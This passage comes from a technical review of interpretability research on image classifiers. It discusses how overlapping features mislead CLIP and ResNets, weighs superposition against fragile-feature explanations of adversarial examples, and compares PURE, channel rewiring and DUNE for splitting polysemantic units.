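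This inference is sensible because the four networks learned from the same photographs but differ in design. It is weaker for the igloo, because another network could have the same link and still answer "corridor" if corridor started with a larger lead. Comparing the margins before and after the edit would settle this. The blue water may not be much of a mistake, since some well-known grottoes are sea caves with bright blue water.

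The size and position of the pasted object also mattered. If it was too small, the classifier still predicted the original class. The igloo worked quite reliably across sizes and positions, the cradle less so, and the laundry machines sometimes produced "aqueduct" instead of "viaduct". Some dependence on size is expected, because a small object raises a channel's average activation only a little.

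Mu and Andreas chose these examples and give no success rate. They also don't report how often an object unrelated to the unit would change the same picture's label. An igloo activates many units besides the one they targeted, so the changed label doesn't prove that this unit was responsible. The units are in the last hidden layer, where the margin formula would give each unit's exact share of the change, but Mu and Andreas don't report those shares.

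### Misleading CLIP with unrelated objects

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated a similar test and measured how often it worked. CLIP can classify images without being trained on a fixed list of classes. Each class gets a short text, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector. The text vectors therefore act as readout weights.

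Gandelsman and colleagues studied the units in the multilayer perceptrons of ViT-B-32, a version of CLIP with 12 transformer layers. These units have little direct effect on the output. Most of their influence passes through later attention heads, which move information between image patches. They isolated the influence that goes from a unit through one later attention head and then straight to the output, and called it the unit's second-order effect.

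Ordinary ablation of layer 9, which sets all the layer's units to their average activations, left accuracy on ImageNet at 52.3%. Replacing only the units' second-order effects with averages lowered it to 29.6%. Removing only this part of their effect does more damage because the later layers can compensate for ordinary ablation.

For most purposes, a unit's second-order effect on an image $I$ is close to a fixed direction $r_n$ times a strength $x_n(I)$, plus a constant. Leaving out the constant and a normalisation step, the unit's contribution to the margin of class 2 over class 1 is then about

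$$x_n(I)\,\big(r_n \cdot (t_2 - t_1)\big)$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the text vectors of the two classes. This has the same form as the margin formula for the last hidden layer, with $x_n(I)$ in place of the activation.

Because $r_n$ lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it as a weighted sum of up to 128 words. The leading words for one unit were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", so a yacht in a picture might push CLIP towards "car". They turned such overlaps into pictures in four steps:

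1. For a pair of classes, choose the 100 units from layers 8 to 10 whose directions best separate them.
2. Score each word by its weight in those units, multiplied by how strongly each unit favours the wrong class, and keep the top 25 words.
3. Have a language model write descriptions that combine these words with the correct class, and have an image generator draw them.
4. Remove by hand any picture that contains the wrong class or lacks the correct one.

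The table shows how many of 100 pictures CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two classes, averaged over three runs. The first baseline used random units, the second took its words from the units' ablation effects, and the third used words similar to the difference between the two class names, without using any units.

| Object shown → wrong class | Random units | Ablation effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
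|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse → automobile | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog → deer | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird → frog | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship → truck | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship → automobile | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

On average, 9.7 in 100 pictures from the second-order method misled CLIP, versus about 2 for each of the two better baselines. The result for dogs is the clearest. For birds, the second-order method averaged 8.0 (standard deviation 4.5) and similar words averaged 5.0 (standard deviation 2.9), so three runs are too few to establish a difference. The random units are a useful control because their pictures were also full of odd objects, yet CLIP rarely misclassified them.

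Even so, CLIP classified most of the pictures correctly, including at least three quarters of the dogs. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that units may interfere with one another, so that a unit that pushes towards one class may not fire while another unit pushes towards a different class. The language model and the image generator also made mistakes.

The generator drew each picture from scratch, so there is no matching picture without the added objects to show how far they moved the margin. The experiment is good evidence that the overlaps found in these units affect CLIP's answers, but it can't attribute a mistake to one unit because the words came from 100 units at a time.

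### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that a person sees the same picture, but the network labels it differently. The usual method is to adjust all the pixels repeatedly in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping each pixel close to its original value.

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for inspecting how an adversarial attack affects single units. The tool ranks every unit in the last convolutional layer by its vulnerability to the attack, and shows which part of the image stimulates a chosen unit before and after the change. For example, a user could check whether a wheel unit begins to respond to part of a plane when an attack makes the classifier label the plane a car.

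Li and colleagues describe an earlier tool, Bluff, that sorts units into those active for the original class, for the wrong class, for both, and only for attacked images. The last group is hard to explain by features of the two classes. They evaluated their own tool through case studies and expert feedback, which is evidence that it is useful, but not that particular units cause attacks to succeed.

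### Attacks that use overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis, and Stevinson and colleagues, give a more general explanation based on superposition. Ordinary pictures contain few features at once, so the false readings from overlapping directions stay small, but an attacker can raise many features together. If 100 features each overlap the direction for a jet of water by 0.1, raising each feature by 0.1 gives a false reading of 1 for the jet.

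Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 networks on data that ranged from every feature being present to each being absent 90% of the time. They measured superposition as features per dimension,

$$\frac{\|W\|_F^2}{m}$$

where $\|W\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$ and $m$ is the number of hidden units. A feature that the network represents has a direction of length about 1, so this counts the features per hidden unit. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of features instead, which must be a slip, because the result could then hardly exceed 1.)

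Networks with more features per dimension were easier to attack. The correlation was about 0.99 with the type of attack Elhage and colleagues used. With a stronger attack, vulnerability also rose overall but dipped where the network had arranged its features in opposite pairs.

Changing how often features appear also changes the test data, so Gorton and Lewis reversed the experiment by training new networks on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. These networks were harder to attack and had fewer features per dimension than networks trained on equally sparse data without attacked inputs. They were often even harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

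Stevinson and colleagues worked out what the arrangement does. In their toy task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. The network compresses the evidence into a few hidden units and computes the class scores from those. For an attack of limited total size that raises a wrong class $t$ against the correct class $s$, the best change to input $i$ is proportional to

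$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

where $v_i$ is the pattern that input $i$ adds to the hidden units, and $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the readout weights of the two classes. The second factor is again a difference between readout weights, as in the margin formula.

They give an example with three classes and two hidden units. In both of these networks, the attack is meant to turn class 1 into class 2:

| Evidence for | Pattern in network A | Change in A | Pattern in network B | Change in B |
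|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Class 2 | (0, 1) | +1 | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Class 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | (0.71, −0.71) | −1.41 |

In network A, class 3 affects both hidden units equally and plays no part in the attack. In network B, evidence for class 3 raises the first hidden unit and lowers the second, so it favours class 1 over class 2. The attack on network B therefore changes the evidence for class 3 most, even though class 3 is neither the correct answer nor the wrong answer that the attack produces.

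Attacks found by the usual step-by-step search closely matched this formula. The similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two hidden dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 means the same direction and a random change scores about 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In that network, an attack could change the answer only by changing which class really had the most evidence.

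With two hidden dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The added difficulty of having more classes can't explain the whole drop, because a network with ten classes and five hidden dimensions still scored 87.2%.

### The same tests on image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then attacked their vision transformers with a narrow layer before the class scores. When an attack turned a truck into a car, for example, it also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. For each attack, they compared these side effects on the other classes with the effects they expected from the overlap between readout weights. These are the results for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range:

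| Width of the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with expected side effects | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also rose as the layer narrowed on three other datasets. In a ResNet-50, it went from 0.33 with ten dimensions to 0.80 with two. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 97.2% to 94.5%, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the rise. The correlation rose even in transformers without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, as a stronger weight penalty cut the number of dimensions in effective use from 29 to 6.

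However, some of this correlation comes from how it is measured. An attack that moves the activations roughly along $w_t - w_s$ produces roughly the expected side effects in any network with this kind of readout. When the classes hardly overlap, there is little to predict, so the correlation falls. The result explains why an attack on trucks affects horses, but doesn't show that the overlap made the network easy to attack.

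The last column of the table is a problem for that stronger claim. Widening the layer cut the overlap by about four fifths but barely changed accuracy under attack, whereas in the toy task it stopped the attacks completely. Features may still overlap in earlier layers, or the attacks may have another cause. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images did improve with the wider layer, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues use this contrast to argue that vulnerability isn't simply a lack of capacity. They claim only that superposition is enough to create adversarial examples, not that it is always needed.

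In the networks the researchers trained only on CIFAR-10, certain overlaps recurred from one random start to the next, with cat closer to dog, for instance. When they instead started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was close to 100%, and the classes became about equally spaced in a random order. They suggest that the overlaps reflect which classes are hard for a network to tell apart. If so, the overlap between two classes may be a result of ordinary confusion as much as a cause of it.

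Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet-18 networks that had been through different amounts of adversarial training. The sparse autoencoder's error, their stand-in for superposition, was lower for the more robust networks. (The layer widths they list, up to 2,048 channels, belong to a ResNet-50, so it's unclear which network they measured.)

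They know of no other reason why the error would fall, but it could also fall if adversarial training concentrates the activations in fewer dimensions, making them easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. Using fewer dimensions would not necessarily mean less superposition, since overlap increased in the transformers that did so.

They also counted the autoencoder's active features on 100,000 ordinary and attacked images. In the last block, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a weaker single-step attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that an attack raises many features slightly, although the count doesn't show which of them changed the label.

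### Overlap or fragile evidence?

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019. They argued that training images contain patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the class. A tiny change to the pixels can add or remove these patterns, so an adversarial example would then contain real evidence for the wrong class. This disagreement resembles the one over the blue water and the igloo, which was about whether a link came from the photographs or from one network.

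The best evidence for fragile patterns is an experiment with deliberately wrong labels, which Gorton and Lewis list among the results that any explanation must account for. Experimenters alter pictures of dogs until a network classifies them as cats, label them "cat", and train a new network on pictures altered and labeled this way. Every label looks wrong to a person, but the new network classifies ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must contain something useful for recognizing cats.

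Gorton and Lewis reply that when useful features overlap, attacks also activate combinations of them, which could teach the new network something real. This is possible, but they don't test it. It also requires the two networks to have similar overlaps, since otherwise the new network would learn little from an alteration that imitates a cat in the original one.

The toy experiments distinguish between the explanations better. In Stevinson and colleagues' task, every input is by definition evidence for one class, so an attack has no fragile patterns to use. Attacks still succeeded whenever the classes had to share dimensions, so fragile patterns can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

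The same researchers tested whether an attack on one toy network also worked on another. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. Each pair of networks had learned from the same kind of data, which suggests that attacks depend on how a network arranges its classes and not only on patterns in the data.

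The results from real networks fit either explanation. Image classifiers trained on the same pictures develop similar overlaps and also have the same fragile patterns available, so attacks should transfer under either explanation. The lower autoencoder error after adversarial training also fits both, because a network that stops using fragile patterns has fewer features to represent. The two causes could also work together. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on how its direction overlaps with the directions that decide the class.

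One could distinguish fragile evidence from overlap in a real network by taking the features that an attack raises most and checking whether they help identify the wrongly predicted class in ordinary photographs. Features that do would count as fragile evidence, while those that don't would suggest overlap.

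## Splitting a mixed unit into separate parts

The clean room unit that also responds to igloos passes a single number to the next layer, and that number doesn't indicate which feature was in the picture. Unrelated features that activate the same unit usually do so through different units in the layer below, since a unit that detects ice seldom fires on laboratory benches. Three recent methods use this difference to divide a mixed unit into parts, ideally with one feature each.

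### Sorting images by their causes

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this without changing the network. They studied units in the last hidden layer of several ResNets, in three steps:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the unit most.
2. For each image, estimate how much every unit in the layer below contributed to that activation.
3. Group images with similar lists of contributions, using k-means, which sorts items into a number of groups chosen in advance (here usually two).

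The estimate is activation times gradient, with the unit's own activation in place of a class score. The contribution of lower unit $i$ to unit $k$ is

$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}$$

One ResNet-50 unit fires for lipstick and wild boars, another for printed letters and orcas, and a third for badgers and for the ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. PURE separated the two concepts in each pair.

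An earlier approach grouped images by all the activations in the unit's layer, which reflect everything in the picture. If a unit responded to vegetation on the horizon, this approach could treat two similar horizons as very different because one photograph also contained a boat and the other an aeroplane. PURE groups images using only the information that reached the unit. Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP to compare the relevant image regions and found that PURE's groups were more distinct than those from the earlier approach.

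Most units seemed to have one main feature. Splitting increased the similarity within groups for most of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-50, but the increase was large for only a few hundred.

One unit's top images include toy windmills and dogs. The unit seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in both the windmills' sails and the dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in separate groups, but PURE doesn't. However, PURE can also divide a single feature, because k-means returns two groups even when there is only one.

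PURE can assign a new image to the nearest group, which suggests what feature activated the unit. But the parts exist only in the analysis, so nobody can switch one of them off.

### Rewiring a channel

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the separate parts into the network. They first looked for channels in a ResNet-50 that matter to at least two classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to the class score on more than 75% of the class's training images.

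One way to test whether two classes share a feature is to average the contributions a channel receives from the layer below for each class, then compare the two lists of averages. The channel counts as polysemantic if their cosine similarity is below 0.5, where 1 means that the lower channels contribute in the same proportions for both classes. One channel that matters for both digital clocks and cauliflowers has a similarity of 0.47, so it counts as polysemantic.

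They replaced that channel with three. The clock part has all the original incoming weights except those from lower channels that matter mainly to cauliflowers, and the cauliflower part is the reverse. Both parts now include the connections that belong to neither class in particular, so a third channel contains only those connections, and the network subtracts it:

$$\text{original} = \text{clock part} + \text{cauliflower part} - \text{common part}$$

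Across all the polysemantic channels found in the paper, the part for the class in the picture averaged 114% of the original activation for the first class and 125% for the second. The part for the other class averaged −9% in one case and −21% in the other, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which is which. The common part was close to zero.

The separation wasn't perfect. A synthetic image designed to activate the clock part still showed faint cauliflower patterns, perhaps because the two parts share many connections.

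The method needs class labels, so it would miss polysemantic units that matter to only one class, such as a unit that responds to both jets of water and flags but only in pictures of fireboats. Hesse and colleagues also chose their thresholds by hand and present the work as a proof of concept.

### Dividing the incoming weights

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed the need for labels. Their method works on any unit that adds up weighted inputs from the layer below:

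1. Run a probing dataset through the network and collect the image positions where the unit responds most strongly.
2. At each position, multiply each lower unit's activation by its weight to the unit. This gives the exact contributions, $c_j = w_j q_j$. Then scale each list to length 1, so that only the proportions count.
3. Group similar lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that chooses the number of groups itself and leaves out unclear cases. Average the lists in each group.
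4. Create one part per group and divide every incoming weight among the parts. If a lower unit matters clearly more to one part, that part gets the whole weight. If no part stands out, they all get equal shares. (With three or more parts, several can also share a weight and exclude the rest.)
5. Add the parts together to recover the original unit.

In the main test, step 1 used 400,000 responses per unit, about a sixth of those available. These included many moderate activations, which Network Dissection's 0.5% threshold would discard.

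Suppose a unit responds to jets of water and dogs' faces, and gets its input from three lower units that detect spray, fur and bright edges. To keep the example small, each of the unit's two groups contains one picture.

| Input | Original weight | Activation, jet picture | Activation, dog picture | Weight to jet part | Weight to dog part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray unit | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
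| Fur unit | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Edge unit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bias | −0.4 | – | – | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The contributions are (1.9, 0.1, 0.4) for the jet picture and (0.1, 1.4, 0.4) for the dog picture. Scaled to length 1, they become (0.98, 0.05, 0.21) and (0.07, 0.96, 0.27), and their cosine similarity is only 0.17.

Suppose a part gets all of a weight only if its scaled contribution is more than twice the other part's. The jet part then gets the weight on the spray unit, and the dog part gets the weight on the fur unit. Their contributions for the edge unit are too close (0.21 against 0.27), so each part gets half of that weight. DUNE sets this margin separately for every unit. It divides the bias in proportion to each part's average share of the weights, which is half each here.

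| Picture | Jet part | Dog part | Sum | Original unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The parts sum exactly to the original unit on every image because their weights and biases add up to the original ones. Any division would do the same, even a random one, so exact reconstruction is not evidence that the parts match real features, which has to be tested separately.

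The method also depends on the lower units being reasonably distinct. If the spray unit fired just as strongly on fur, both pictures would produce similar contributions, and the mixed unit would be much harder for DUNE to split.

### Clear parts or exact reconstruction

Sparse autoencoders are the main alternative. They don't divide existing units but learn a new, larger set of features for the whole layer. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe a common version that turns a layer's activations $h$ into a longer list $z$ and back again:

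$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e,\ k) \qquad \hat h = W_d z - b_d$$

TopK keeps the $k$ highest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$. Because only a few features can be active at once, some difference usually remains. If $\hat h$ replaces $h$ in the network, the later layers then receive an approximation of $h$.

Bağcı and colleagues compared the two approaches on DINOv2, a general vision model trained without labels. They split 768 units in its last layer into about eight parts each and trained autoencoders with eight times as many features as units. They measured accuracy on ImageNet classification.

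They tested how clear the parts were in two main ways:

- The coherence score takes the 100 images that activate a part most and measures how similar the model's own representations are at the positions where the part fires most strongly. Images with stronger activations count for more, and 100 means that all the representations are identical.
- The simulation score tests how well a single concept predicts a part's activation. The researchers choose the concept on one set of images. On other images, a separate model estimates how strongly the concept is present, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, times 100. Unlike coherence, it also covers weak responses.

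The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in the layer's activations that each method recovers.

| Method | Coherence | Simulation | Accuracy | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 10.49 | 84.3% | 100% |
| JumpReLU autoencoder | 22.59 | 8.13 | 84.27% | 99.97% |
| Archetypal autoencoder | 51.56 | 33.01 | 81.26% | 84.75% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 56.92 | 31.80 | 82.86% | 90.28% |
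| DUNE | 64.85 | 34.09 | 84.29% | 100% |

The JumpReLU autoencoder reconstructs the layer almost perfectly, but its features are less coherent than the original units. The other two autoencoders have much clearer features but lose one to three points of accuracy. DUNE avoids this loss, but its lead over the Archetypal autoencoder on the simulation score is only slightly larger than the variation between DUNE's own runs.

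Having more parts doesn't by itself explain the improvement. When Bağcı and colleagues divided the weights at random, the coherence score was 35.71 and the simulation score was 13.42, close to the original units' scores. DUNE's parts are still far from perfectly predictable, since their simulation score of 34 is a correlation of 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation.

In a third test, three vision-language models compared the top images for pairs of parts or features from different methods and chose the more coherent set. They chose DUNE's parts in 67% of the comparisons that included them, and the original units in 43%. Semi-NMF, an older way to break down activations, scored higher, at 78%, but lowered classification accuracy by about six points.

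The trade-off is weaker in a vision transformer trained to classify images. Replacing its activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction lowered accuracy by at most about 0.2 points, even though most of the autoencoders recovered only 80–92% of the variation. Perhaps the missing information hardly affected the class scores. DUNE raised coherence in this network from 36.42 to 71.05 and simulation from 11.31 to 42.90.

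DUNE did less well on ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the comparison. Coherence rose from 9.94 to 32.66, but simulation barely changed, from 18.2 to 18.53, while the Matching Pursuit autoencoder reached 32.97. This matters because most research on confusing units has used convolutional networks. (All the autoencoder figures come from training runs by Bağcı and colleagues, who chose the settings by giving reconstruction and sparsity equal weight. Other settings could give different results.)

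The number of parts also depends partly on the chosen number of responses and minimum group size. With 60,000 responses per unit instead of 400,000, the average in DINOv2 fell from about eight parts to four, and 673 of the 768 units still had more than one. With 400,000 responses and a smaller minimum group size, the average rose to about 11. So the number of parts isn't a count of the features a unit detects, and a unit with several parts isn't necessarily polysemantic.

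### What a split can do about confusion

Splitting a unit doesn't change any class score by itself. DUNE adds the parts together before the next layer, so they all share the original unit's outgoing weights.

Suppose the unit that responds to jets and dogs' faces is in the last hidden layer, with readout weights of 0.9 for fireboat and 0.7 for Maltese dog. On the dog picture, the other units contribute 3.0 to the Maltese dog score and 2.9 to the fireboat score. The mixed unit's activation is 1.5, which adds 1.05 to Maltese dog and 1.35 to fireboat, so the classifier wrongly picks fireboat, with a score of 4.25 against 4.05.

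The split shows that the dog's face causes this mistake, because the dog part supplies 1.4 of the 1.5. Correcting it requires a further change. The table compares three options, and the last column shows how much each one lowers the fireboat score on the jet picture.

| Change | Maltese dog score, dog picture | Fireboat score, dog picture | Fireboat score lost, jet picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 4.25 | 0 |
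| Switch off the whole unit | 3.00 | 2.90 | 1.80 |
| Switch off the dog part | 3.07 | 2.99 | 0.09 |
| Set the dog part's weight to fireboat to zero | 4.05 | 2.99 | 0.09 |

All three changes correct the dog picture, but switching off the whole unit also removes most of the evidence that a jet provides for fireboat. Switching off the dog part avoids that, although it also takes away evidence for Maltese dog. Giving the dog part its own readout weights keeps both kinds of useful evidence. Editing the readout weights of an unsplit unit can't do this, because every weight applies to both features. (In a ResNet, the network sets negative values to zero only after adding the parts. Anyone who gives the parts separate readout weights also has to decide what to do when one part is negative.)

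Splitting a unit helps when the unit is polysemantic. It could also help with a spurious feature if that feature and the real one reach the unit through different lower units. It can't resolve a conflict between classes that share a feature. If the unit's weights favour fireboat over fountain, the part that responds to water jets will also favour fireboat.

DUNE splits each unit separately, so the same feature can turn up as a part of many units, and removing its influence would require finding all of those parts. An autoencoder may gather a feature from across the layer, which makes it easier to suppress in one step, but its reconstruction of the layer can change some of the classifier's answers even before anyone edits a feature.

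Dreyer et al., Hesse et al. and Bağcı et al. don't report whether changing a part altered how often a network confused one class with another. The closest experiment, in *DUNE*, tested image captions from LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes pictures and answers questions about them. For 2,955 pairs of a picture and an object in it, the researchers asked the model a question such as "Is there a cake in the image?" and found the parts that most favoured "yes" over "no". They then suppressed those parts and checked whether the new caption still mentioned the object.

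One DUNE setting removed the object from 54% of captions and kept 67% of the other objects named in the original captions. At similar removal rates, the Matching Pursuit autoencoder kept 60% of the other objects and the original units kept 41%. Reconstruction error also reduced this share. Before any suppression, captions from the Archetypal autoencoder's reconstruction kept only 80% of the other objects, compared with 97% for both DUNE and the original units.

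Some edits replaced one object with another. Suppressing the dog parts in one picture produced a caption that mentioned a bird, and in another picture a train became a tractor. Suppressing a part in a classifier could also correct one confusion and start another. DUNE would suit a test of this because the split alone leaves every answer unchanged, so any difference in the confusion matrix would come from the edit.
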